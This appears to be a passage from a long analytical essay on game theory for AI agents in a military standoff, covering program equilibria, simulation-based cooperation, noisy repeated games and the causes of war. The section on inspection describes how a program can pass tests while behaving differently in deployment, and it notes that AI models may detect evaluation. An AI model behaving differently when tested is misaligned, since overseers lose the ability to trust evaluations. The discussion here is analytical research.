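They also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common. At or above these thresholds, every population ended in full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling with occasional cooperation.

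A less cautious program is more lenient in that it cooperates on weaker evidence. In these experiments, this leniency made cooperation possible with much poorer inspection, whereas programs that demanded certainty could not sustain full cooperation if any doubt remained. The strike threshold of 0.6 in the original standoff means that A should hold whenever the chance of B holding is at least 0.4, which is less cautious than any level in the table.

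DUPOC loses its guarantee if it acts on a belief, because it may assign most of the probability to cooperative programs when it is facing a defector that resembles them.

CUPOD did badly even when the programs could identify each other perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 populations with random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in all 1,000, the unconditional cooperator in 962, and CUPOD in none. DUPOC cooperates with the unconditional cooperator because it can easily prove that the other program will cooperate. It cannot prove this about CUPOD, so it exploits CUPOD. An agent that wants others to trust its restraint may therefore do better to make that restraint easy to verify than to keep a retaliation clause that makes its behavior hard to predict.

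I would not read much into the exact numbers. The eight simple programs are a tiny sample of what an owner could submit, although the equilibria at full transparency had the same rates of cooperation when Duclaux and colleagues used libraries of seven, ten or twelve. Two of the match-ups also depend on whether a proof that another program's search failed can fit within the budget, which is an open mathematical question. The figures in the table are for the case where it cannot. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at higher caution levels it also occurs in isolated ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold. The game is also a prisoner's dilemma, in which Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI agents.

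### Inspection that a rival can evade

Transparency helps only if it reveals what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that an owner has "undetectable deviations" if the owner can always replace the program they planned to submit with one that looks the same to the other side but takes any action the owner chooses. They prove that if both owners can do this, inspection adds nothing, because the outcomes of the program game's equilibria are then exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. This result does not cover equilibria in which owners choose programs at random.

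To prove this, suppose that in some equilibrium A's action is not its best reply to B's action. A's owner could then submit a lookalike program that does play the best reply. B's program would receive the same information and so act as before, and A's owner would gain. But no owner can gain by switching programs in an equilibrium, so A must already have been playing its best reply. The same is true of B.

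In a prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual defection as the only possible outcome. In the original standoff, it leaves two possible outcomes, both sides holding or both striking, and this kind of inspection gives neither side a reason to expect one over the other.

An owner can deviate undetected by showing inspectors one version of an agent and deploying another. Duclaux and colleagues give a subtler example, in which inspectors test a program on a set of inputs without seeing its code. The owner can then make the program behave well on those inputs and in any way the owner chooses on the rest. Testing can deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the tests from real use. They note the same concern about AI models, which may detect when they are being evaluated.

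### Simulation and a small chance of cooperating outright

A could also try to predict B by running it, but if B runs A in turn, the simulations may never end. Oesterheld proposed a simple solution in 2019 and describes it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). In his solution, A cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, A runs B to see how B would act against A, and copies that move.

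Suppose A and B both use this program with ε = 0.1. A draws a random number and, based on the result, simulates B. The simulated B also draws a number and, based on the result, simulates A. This simulated A gets the one-in-ten result that makes it cooperate without running another simulation. The simulated B copies that, and the real A copies the simulated B. Every chain eventually ends in cooperation, after nine simulations on average, so both real programs always cooperate.

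Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so each owner gets 3. If B's owner switched to an unconditional defector, it would get 4 the one time in ten that A cooperated and 1 the rest of the time. That averages 1.3, so the owner would do worse by switching. The two programs are in equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3. Against the unconditional defector, A would average 0.9 instead of the 1 it could get by always defecting. A therefore loses an average of 0.1 if it meets an unconditional defector, but gains 2 with a program like itself.

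The program would also work in the version of the standoff where a surprise strike wins outright. With ε = 0.1, an unconditional attacker would average −52, compared with 0 for holding. A would average −64 against that attacker instead of −60. A smaller ε would reduce this loss but require more computation. At ε = 0.01, the average chain has 99 simulations.

Both programs take whichever action ends the chain of simulations. If they defected outright with probability ε and otherwise copied, every chain would end in defection and both would always defect. Here a little leniency produces cooperation, whereas CUPOD's lenient default produced defection when the budget was large. The results differ because the simulating programs copy a choice that one of them has already made, while each CUPOD predicts that the other will defect, and the prediction comes true because both act on it.

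Simulation is also compatible with proof search. Oesterheld shows that his program and DUPOC cooperate with each other. If DUPOC finds a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, DUPOC cooperates, and the simulating program copies it. The forecast of cooperation is therefore self-fulfilling, and Löb's theorem again supplies the proof. (Oesterheld ignores the limit on proof length for simplicity.)

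A small chance of outright cooperation would also fix the problem of two CUPODs. Suppose each cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise searches for a proof that the other is certain to defect. No such proof exists, because the other always has some chance of cooperating. Both searches fail and both programs cooperate, whatever their budgets. However, a hostile program could exploit this by cooperating once in a million encounters, since CUPOD could then never prove that it was certain to defect. CUPOD's owner could instead have it defect on a proof that the other will defect with probability at least 99%, but then the self-fulfilling proof becomes possible again unless ε is above 1%.

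### How far simulation can go

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* examines which outcomes programs can sustain if they only simulate each other, and compares these with what is possible when programs can compare code. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs that can compare code can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

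Oesterheld's original program cannot do this, and with three or more players it may never finish. If every program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, and ε is small, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations can keep growing. The paper's new design draws a number of rounds at random, then gives the simulated programs random numbers that place them in earlier rounds, so the process has to end. When all the programs share the same random numbers, this design can sustain any payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

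Without shared random numbers, the design sustains fewer outcomes. It still works in games where each player's action makes a separate contribution to each player's payoff and the contributions are added together. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 is one such game, because the other player's cooperation always adds 3 to a player's payoff and the player's own defection always adds 1.

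A single simulation can miss a program that defects at random, only some of the time. In the paper's example, player 1 has $3 and can either keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulated program is fair. If player 2's program is greedy a quarter of the time, it averages $2.25, which is more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, the same program averages about $1.69. With two simulations, player 2 does best by always being fair. Similarly, if A ran B once and saw it hold, A would have only weak evidence that B doesn't strike at random.

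A can run B's code without understanding it, which makes simulation better suited than proof search to neural networks. But A would need a copy of the system that B's owner will deploy, and B would have to behave the same way in a simulation as in a real crisis. Rival states would find both conditions hard to check.

### Which kinds of leniency this supports

The results most strongly support leniency as a starting point. A program that has a small probability of cooperating outright loses little against a committed defector, and two such programs that simulate each other can reach mutual cooperation. This resembles the occasional generosity that helps some strategies in repeated games, although here the whole exchange takes place within a single decision. The experiments with eight programs provide weaker support for cooperating on good but incomplete evidence.

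Cooperating unless one can prove that the other will defect is much riskier. This rule works in the standoff if both agents are lenient and neither can analyse the other well, but it can lead to war when their analysis improves. The danger comes from the exception. If A and B each strike because they predict that the other will, both predictions can be correct and still be the only reason for the war.

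A's owner could reduce this danger by restricting what counts as grounds for a strike. These could include evidence that B has already launched an attack, or that B would attack an agent that always holds, because A's believing either claim does not make it true. A forecast of how B will respond to A's own code can become true because A believes it, so it is a poor reason to strike even when the analysis behind it is sound.

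DUPOC avoids the problem if the agents can prove that they will cooperate. Otherwise, it is just a strict default. When A can neither prove anything about B nor run a faithful copy of it, none of these designs helps A decide, and the choice between holding and striking again depends on the probabilities and payoffs.

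## Repeated games with errors: tournaments and laboratory experiments

When A cannot work out from B's code what B will do, it can still look at B's past behavior. Game theorists study this kind of evidence with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. In versions with errors, or "noise", a player sometimes defects by accident or mistakes the other's cooperation for a defection. A player who sees an apparent defection then has to guess whether it was deliberate, much as A has to guess whether an alarm is real.

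### How one mistake spreads

The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. Neither tournament included accidental errors in the programs' moves.

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat with the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and B defects by accident in round 10. In round 11 A copies that defection, while B copies A's cooperation from round 10. They swap roles in round 12 and every round after that, so each alternates between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. Only another error can end this. An error that turns a defection into cooperation gets both players cooperating again, but one that turns cooperation into a defection leaves both defecting,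 for 1 each per round, until the next error.

In a very long game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternating retaliation and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player therefore averages 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general formula, (R + P + S + T)/4, and notes that two players choosing at random would do equally well.

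The error rate is missing from that formula because rarer errors delay the damage without reducing its long-run average. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically however low the noise is. But when errors are rare, short games often end before one occurs. If each player errs 1% of the time, a pair cooperates for about 50 rounds on average before the first mistake, and a ten-round game has an 82% chance of containing no mistakes.

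Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a computer tournament to find strategies that cope better with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The effective strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. In another tournament, run by Donninger, every move had a 10% chance of being reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that tit-for-tat finished sixth out of 21. One of the programs that beat it was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. Two others estimated how responsive their opponent was and chose their moves accordingly, so patience was not the only thing that helped.

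### How much to forgive

A generous version of tit-for-tat cooperates after some fraction g of the other player's defections. If g is too low, feuds last a long time, and if it is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose. Molander worked out the most generous value that gives a stingier player no advantage:

g = the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P)

The first limit on g concerns a player who defects once and then cooperates again. With the traditional payoffs, that player gains 2 in the round of the defection (5 instead of 3). In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, and if that happens it loses 3 (0 instead of 3). It gains nothing overall if 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be no higher than 1/3. The second limit concerns a player who always defects. It gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, which averages no more than 3 if g is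 at most 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so the generous player should forgive one defection in three.

The benefit of forgiving, and its cost against a hostile player, follow from a payoff formula for long games that Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reprints. If 1% of all moves go wrong, the average scores per round are:

| Share of defections forgiven | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a constant defector | The defector's score |
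|---|---|---|---|
| None (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| One in ten | 2.91 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
| One in three | 2.97 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| All | 2.99 | 0.04 | 4.94 |

Forgiving one defection in ten yields roughly nine tenths of the gain from forgiving one in three, and loses much less against a hostile player. An owner who suspects a rival is hostile therefore has good reason to keep the rate of forgiveness well below Molander's limit.

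Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund also arrived at forgiving one in three defections in 1992, by simulating evolution. Grim repeated their simulation with 121 strategies, each defined by its chance of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. Strategies that scored well became more common in the next generation. Those that almost always defected did best at first because they could exploit many generous players. Once those players were scarce, tit-for-tat took over, and it had practically eliminated the defectors by the 250th generation. It was then replaced by a version that forgave 10% of defections, followed by versions that forgave 20% and 30%. Grim's set had no rate closer to a third than 30%.

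This result is weaker support for generosity than it appears. The winning strategy shrank to less than a trillionth of its original share before it recovered, so it would have died out in any realistic population. It also depended on stricter players to remove the defectors first. When Nowak and Sigmund left tit-for-tat and its close relatives out of the starting mix, most of their runs ended in constant defection.

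### Admitting a mistake

Forgiveness relies on the injured player to end a feud, but the player who made the mistake can also end it. Contrite tit-for-tat does not retaliate when its own accidental defection provoked the other player's defection. If B defects by accident in round 10, A retaliates in round 11, but B still cooperates in round 12. A also cooperates in round 12 because B cooperated in round 11, which ends the feud. Contrition doesn't let a hostile player defect unpunished, because a contrite player still retaliates against every defection it did not provoke.

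Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generous and contrite tit-for-tat in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When they had, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

However, a contrite player has to know that it made the mistake. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which the player responsible can notice. If A instead misreads a harmless move by B as an attack and retaliates, A thinks its retaliation was justified, while B sees a defection it did nothing to provoke, so neither has a reason to be contrite. Contrition can then help only if A finds out that B's move was harmless.

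A third remedy, called Pavlov (or win-stay, lose-shift), is to repeat the last move after a good payoff and change it after a bad one. After an accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect for one round and then both return to cooperation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that Pavlov succeeded in evolutionary simulations. But Pavlov goes back to cooperating after every round of mutual defection, so a constant defector can exploit it every second round, which would be a weakness in a defence agent.

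### What people do

The results of computer tournaments depend on which programs people enter, so experiments on how people themselves play are also useful. Fudenberg and colleagues recruited 384 people for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

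When the benefit was 3, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher benefits there were also cooperative equilibria, and people cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. An estimated 60% to 63% of people at these higher benefits used strategies that overlook a first defection, compared with 18% when the benefit was 3. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

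Fudenberg and colleagues then calculated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies that people had actually used:

| Strategy | Benefit 3 | Benefit 4 | Benefit 5 | Benefit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Defect forever after two bad rounds in a row | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
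| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Defect once, then tit-for-two-tats | 1.93 | 9.14 | 14.87 | 29.73 |

Leniency did well wherever cooperation was an equilibrium, but its advantage over tit-for-tat was small. At a benefit of 8, tit-for-two-tats earned about 2% more than tit-for-tat, and both earned far more than constant defection, so being willing to cooperate at all mattered much more than being slow to punish. At a benefit of 3, however, tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much as constant defection.

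At a benefit of 4, the best lenient strategy ignored a single round with a defection, but after two in a row it defected for the rest of the game. Forgiving strategies did better at the two higher benefits, where there was more cooperation to return to.

The last row of the table shows how leniency could be exploited. At the three higher benefits, a player who opened with a deliberate defection and then behaved well would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, because so many partners let the first defection pass. Hardly anyone tried it. Tit-for-two-tats was also never an equilibrium, since a partner can defect every second round without defecting twice in a row. A hostile owner with time to study A's code would presumably find these weaknesses more often than the volunteers did.

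Strictness can also limit what a player learns. At a benefit of 8, an estimated 23% of people always defected, although this earned the least of any strategy in the table. Fudenberg and colleagues think that these players seldom cooperated and so had little chance to learn that cooperation would earn more. An agent with a strict default could have the same problem, because it would rarely find out whether its rivals would have cooperated.

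Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar tested generosity more directly in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* by using a programmed partner. People decided how many coins to give the partner each round, and it gave back either exactly as many as it had received or one more. When errors made some gifts smaller than intended, cooperation fell with the strict partner, but the extra coin was enough to overcome the effect. One coin is a small concession, however, and a standoff in which the only choices are to hold or to strike has no equivalent.

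### When generosity does worse

*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor, 1993), a more general analysis of noisy tournaments, finds a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. If one player cannot tell the other's accidents from deliberate defections, any leniency toward accidents also extends to deliberate defections. An AI system's owner can choose how much exploitation to risk, but cannot avoid that choice by designing a cleverer strategy. Better monitoring would make the trade-off less severe.

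Bendor also shows that noise can help cooperation emerge among players who start out hostile. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players who both open with a defection would defect forever and get 1 each per round. With errors, an accidental act of cooperation eventually breaks the deadlock, and their long-run average payoff rises to 2.25.

More doubt does not always call for more leniency either. If half of all moves went wrong, a player's moves would reveal nothing about its intentions. Nobody could reward cooperation or punish defection, and the best reply would be to defect every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore describes the case for generosity as plausible only when errors are fairly rare. It cites a simulation by Kollock in which stinginess did better at high error rates, though other researchers have objected that its strategies were unrepresentative. In the experiment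 by Fudenberg and colleagues, people overlooked a first defection 77% of the time when one move in sixteen went wrong, but 66% when one in eight did. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) reports that in some games, evolving populations lost some of the benefits of cooperation once the minimum error rate reached only about 1%.

Which strategies are competing matters at least as much as the noise. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) replayed the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving 1980s code. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays. But the 63 entrants cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time on average, partly because many of the people who wrote them already knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies,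 the best original entrant came 16th. Machine training produced most of the programs ranked above it, and the leading programs cooperated with each other while apparently exploiting weaker opponents.

Knight and colleagues also reran the original field with 1% of moves reversed. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, slightly less than the field's average of 65%, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time and finished below tenth place. Strategies generally did better when they cooperated less than their opponents, the reverse of what Bendor, Kramer and Stout found. Knight and colleagues concede that the rerun is a little unfair, since the 1980s entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

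The same study also contains evidence for generosity. When Knight and colleagues combined the original entrants with a smaller set of later strategies, without noise, a generous strategy came first. A version of tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections came third, just ahead of plain tit-for-tat. They also endorse the advice in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* to be generous in noisy settings, as well as "a little envious". In a blog post, *A new preprint*, Knight calls generalising from Axelrod's tournament "a mistake".

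Generosity does well against players who retaliate but would rather cooperate, and badly against players who are looking for someone to exploit. A faces only B, not a field of 63, so an average over many opponents is of limited use to it. It needs to know which of these two kinds of player B is.

### From repeated games to a standoff

All of these results depend on there being a next round. In the traditional game, a player who forgives a deliberate defection gets 0 points instead of 1, and it can stop forgiving if the defections continue. But a strike that disables A's network could leave A unable to respond.

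In the version of the standoff where a surprise strike wins outright, B gains 20 by striking while A holds. If A can still fight afterwards, and both sides keep striking, B gets −60 in each later round. Let w be the probability that each strike leaves A able to fight another round. B breaks even when 20 = 60w/(1 − w), which gives w = 0.25. If w is lower than that, a surprise strike is profitable even against strict tit-for-tat. If A forgives one strike in three, w has to be at least 0.375, so a generous strategy deters a surprise strike only if A is more likely to be able to fight on. A similar threshold applies in the experiment *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people play against a robot that never forgives a defection. Cooperating with the robot is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is above one half.

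Players can also safely forgive less when the stakes are higher. *Simple evolution* includes a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 41 and the cooperator gets −40. By Molander's formula, a player can safely forgive only one defection in 41 in this game, compared with one in three under the traditional payoffs.

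Generosity may make sense even in a single encounter, because a player can rarely be certain that there will be no other. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated agents that could not be sure whether they would meet a partner again. The agents evolved to cooperate even when almost 90% of encounters were one-offs, because losing a long partnership did more harm than being cheated once. Being cheated once does more harm, however, if it means losing the network.

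In the original standoff, where a strike always means war, B has nothing to gain from a surprise attack, so it needs no threat of later punishment to hold. Repeated contact could still help, because each crisis in which B holds is some evidence, though not conclusive, that it will hold next time. Some people in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues described cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the defections on error. A state planning a surprise attack would have a much stronger reason than they did to build up a good record first.

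The results apply much better to long rivalries made up of many small incidents, such as a drone that strays over a border or a scan of a military network that looks like the start of an intrusion. Each incident does little harm, mistakes are common and there will almost certainly be more incidents. Tit-for-tat can turn one mistake into a feud. Van Lange and colleagues cite the South Korean airliner that flew into Soviet airspace by mistake in 1983. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tension then rose sharply for a short time.

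Forgiving some of these incidents could also make a later crisis less dangerous, because a feud over them could push the prior probability of attack past the 3% or so at which a single alarm justifies a strike. But the rival may test how much it can get away with, so A also needs to keep count of the incidents. Otto Borufsen's entry, one of the better ones in Axelrod's second tournament, did roughly this. It played much like tit-for-tat, with a way of escaping from alternating retaliation, but every 25 rounds it checked its opponent's record and switched to defection if the opponent seemed random or mostly hostile. It beat tit-for-tat in the noisy rerun. A could handle drones and network scans in much the same way, but it would need a separate rule for a suspected disabling strike, because the first one might leave it unable to act on what it learned.

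## Research on why costly conflicts start

A lenient default, such as overlooking a stray drone or a misread network scan, can stop a feud that began by mistake. But wars also begin in other ways, and a lenient default can achieve less if fewer of them start with a misprediction.

### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war damages both sides. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or $30, to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

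If two states do not enjoy gambling and can divide whatever they are fighting over, there is always some split that would give both of them more than a war would. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the two sides missed such a deal, not just that a government expected to gain from fighting.

Fearon thinks rational states can fail to reach a peaceful deal for essentially two reasons. They may have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, and Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. Two countries could draw lots for a holy site, for example, but the loser would still have to honor the result.

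Clifton extends this account to advanced AI and adds two more causes, which are miscoordination and preferences that favor conflict.

### What leniency does about each cause

Suppose B has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. War is now worth $50 to B. A doesn't know about the weapon and offers $40, which B refuses. If A had known, it could have offered $51 and kept $49, far more than the $10 it can expect from a war. But A has no reason to believe B's claims about the weapon, and a demonstration might show A how to counter it. Fearon says Japan had this problem before its war with Russia in 1904.

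A lenient default would stop A from attacking just because it was unsure how hard B would fight, but it would not determine what A should offer. It could even make a deal harder to reach, because a rival that knows A holds back whenever in doubt has a reason to stay hard to read and demand more. Better inspection may not solve this either. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) includes a bargaining model, written with Thomas Jensen, in which complete information prevents war but a partial improvement in information sometimes makes war more likely.

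Commitment problems can arise even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the $100 dispute wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is worth $55 after subtracting the $20 cost of fighting, so each side needs at least $55 to accept peace, but there is only $100 to share. In general, no split is stable if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize. Here the increase is 50 percentage points and the combined costs are 40% of the prize.

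An agent that held back in this situation would be the victim. If both owners could prove that their agents would strike only if they had reliable evidence of an attack, neither would have anything to fear. But each would gain by secretly replacing its agent with one that struck first.

A lenient default does nothing about preventive war, another commitment problem. If B is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so A may prefer to fight now. Fearon stresses that A attacks because it dislikes the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects B to attack. A may have no doubts about B, and then a rule for cases of doubt doesn't apply. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence.

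Leniency helps most with miscoordination, where a peaceful outcome would be stable but the agents fail to reach it. In the original standoff, for example, two lenient agents would both hold when in doubt. Leniency is less useful if the agents have already made incompatible commitments. If each has committed to fight unless it gets $60 of the $100, a lenient default helps only if it overrides that commitment.

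Leniency can make matters worse when an agent's preferences favor conflict. Clifton suggests that training AI systems to beat their opponents, instead of to score well, could make them spiteful. Suppose B counts each point A loses as a gain of 0.7 for itself. If B strikes while A holds, B loses 60 from the war but gains 70 from A's loss of 100. B's net gain is 10, so it attacks an agent that would have left it alone.

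### How a small fear can spread

Schelling illustrated the reciprocal fear of surprise attack with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is frightened and therefore about to shoot.

Fearon doubts that this would lead two states to war if both preferred not to attack, because they could talk to each other. He also notes Powell's argument that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show how one can arise when neither side knows the other's exact payoffs. Their model is about acquiring weapons, but they suggest it can also describe the decision to attack.

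The original standoff fits the model with two changes. First, each agent's loss from war, c, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 90 instead of always being 60, and only that agent knows its value. Second, an agent that strikes a rival that holds gains 1, which partly offsets c. An agent that holds while its rival strikes still loses 100.

If p is the probability that the rival strikes, striking is worth (1 − p) − c and holding is worth −100p. An agent therefore strikes if c is below 1 + 99p.

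Agents with c below 1 strike whatever they expect the other to do. Only 1 agent in 90, or 1.1%, is hostile in this sense. But every other agent now faces at least a 1.1% chance of attack, which raises the cutoff from 1 to 2.1. That means 2.3% of agents strike, which raises the cutoff again:

| Step in the reasoning | An agent strikes if its cost of war is below | Share of agents that strike |
|---|---|---|
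| 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 15.9 | 18% |
| 20 | 57.3 | 64% |
| 25 | 90 | 100% |

Every agent strikes by the 25th step, although almost 99% of them would have held if they had been sure the other agent would too. The game's only equilibrium is for every agent to strike.

The fear spreads this far because there are always some agents slightly less hostile than those who have already decided to strike. With these payoffs, Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that for every c, the share of agents with a cost below c is at least c/100. Suppose 1 agent in 90 is still hostile, but war would cost all the others between 50 and 90. The cutoff again rises to 2.1, but no agent has a cost between 1 and 2.1, so the fear spreads no further. General war is still an equilibrium, but so is an outcome where only the hostile agents strike.

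Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, model just two kinds of agent, one that always strikes and one that prefers to hold if its rival does. With the original standoff's payoffs, peace is possible as long as neither side puts the chance that the other is hostile above 0.6, which is also A's threshold for striking. Whether a 1% chance of meeting a hostile agent can cause a war therefore depends on how many agents are nearly hostile, which nobody has measured for AI systems.

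### When restraint on one side is enough

Baliga and Sjöström find that the fear cannot spread through the whole population if everyone knows one side's preferences. If everyone knows that B would lose 60 in a war, they know that B won't strike over a 1.1% risk. A then has no reason to strike unless it is hostile.

A lenient default could have the same effect if A could verify it. Hostile rivals would attack B 1.1% of the time, so B would lose 1.1 on average, compared with 60 in the general war. This is the best argument for leniency in any of these models, because B benefits even if A's owner promises nothing in return. But it holds only if surprise attacks gain the attacker little. If striking a holding rival gained 54 instead of 1, 60% of rivals would attack B, and B would lose as much on average as in the general war.

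One side's good intentions are not enough to prevent conflict if that side distrusts the other. Suppose everyone knows that B would prefer peace, but B thinks A is probably hostile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that B then attacks out of fear, and even a peaceful A attacks because it expects this. A binding lenient default in B would reassure a peaceful A but leave B exposed to a hostile one.

Talking can also help prevent conflict, even when neither side can verify what the other says. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side sends a friendly or a hostile message before deciding whether to arm. In one equilibrium, these messages reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that hostile types are rare enough. The most peaceful and the most hostile types both send the friendly message, while those in between send the hostile one because they care most about knowing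 what the other side will do. A peaceful agent that receives a friendly message still can't tell whether the sender is peaceful or hostile. But it can rule out the in-between types, and hostile types are rare, so not arming is worth the risk.

Baliga and Sjöström say that talk cannot prevent a conflict caused by a faulty warning system, or one in which striking first brings such a large advantage that both sides would attack anyway.

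### Spirals and failed deterrence

Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts begin. In a spiral, each side arms or threatens because it is afraid, which frightens the other side, so reassurance is the remedy. When deterrence fails, an aggressor attacks because it does not expect enough resistance, so reassurance makes matters worse. Leniency is a remedy for spirals. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their 2004 model cannot show which explanation is right, because it assumes mistrust is the problem.

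It can be hard to tell at the time whether the other side is sincere. In 1935, Britain was unsure of Hitler's strength and aims when it signed an agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of its own. British leaders thought trusting him was worth the risk, but he did not intend to keep the agreement. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and both may well have been sincere. A government that had a rule of trusting the other side when in doubt would have signed both agreements.

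In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) use a bargaining game to examine when aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other and when it discourages it. It encourages aggression when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression is more inclined to back down. This complicates the case for leniency, because restraint is most likely to calm a rival in the situations where the restrained side loses most if the rival attacks first.

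When war is ruinous, the logic can be closer to the game of Chicken, in which each side would rather give way than fight. Suppose A would lose 120 by fighting back but only 100 by giving in. A would then hold back even if it were sure that B was going to strike, and B could attack for even a tiny gain.

In *Conflict and deterrence under strategic risk* (2010), Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that weapons always help keep the peace if both sides have complete information. When each side is unsure what the other will do, adding weapons can make peace easier or harder to sustain, because weapons make war more damaging for an attacker but can also make it more dangerous to be struck first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel also find that unequal strength can favor peace. Balsgaard explains that when one side is much stronger, neither can gain a decisive advantage by striking first, so both have less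 reason to fear a surprise attack.

In Balsgaard's model of repeated arms races, peaceful cooperation becomes less likely when more states refuse to arm no matter what others do, because an aggressive state is less likely to face a response. An agent with a lenient default would respond to clear aggression, but a rival that could keep it permanently unsure whether an act was hostile would benefit in the same way.

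### How misreadings start and end feuds

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study how a misread signal affects a long relationship. In their model, two sides interact over many rounds and take turns moving first. The first mover acts peacefully or aggressively, and the other side responds after seeing an imperfect signal of that act. Aggressive acts always look aggressive, but peaceful ones occasionally do too. The model covers only aggression short of a disabling strike, since both sides survive to play the next round.

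If each side starts 90% confident that the other is peaceful, and 1% of peaceful acts look aggressive, a single apparent act of aggression raises the probability that the other side is hostile from 10% to 92%. With payoffs close to those of the standoff, a 92% probability is more than enough to provoke retaliation.

If A can see that B has misread it, A understands why B retaliates and keeps acting peacefully until B reads it correctly. Two peaceful sides always end up cooperating in this version of the model.

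If A cannot see that B made a mistake, A can only allow for the possibility. A still estimates an 85% probability that B is hostile, so it retaliates too. Neither side ever trusts the other enough to stop, and one misreading in the first round leads to permanent conflict.

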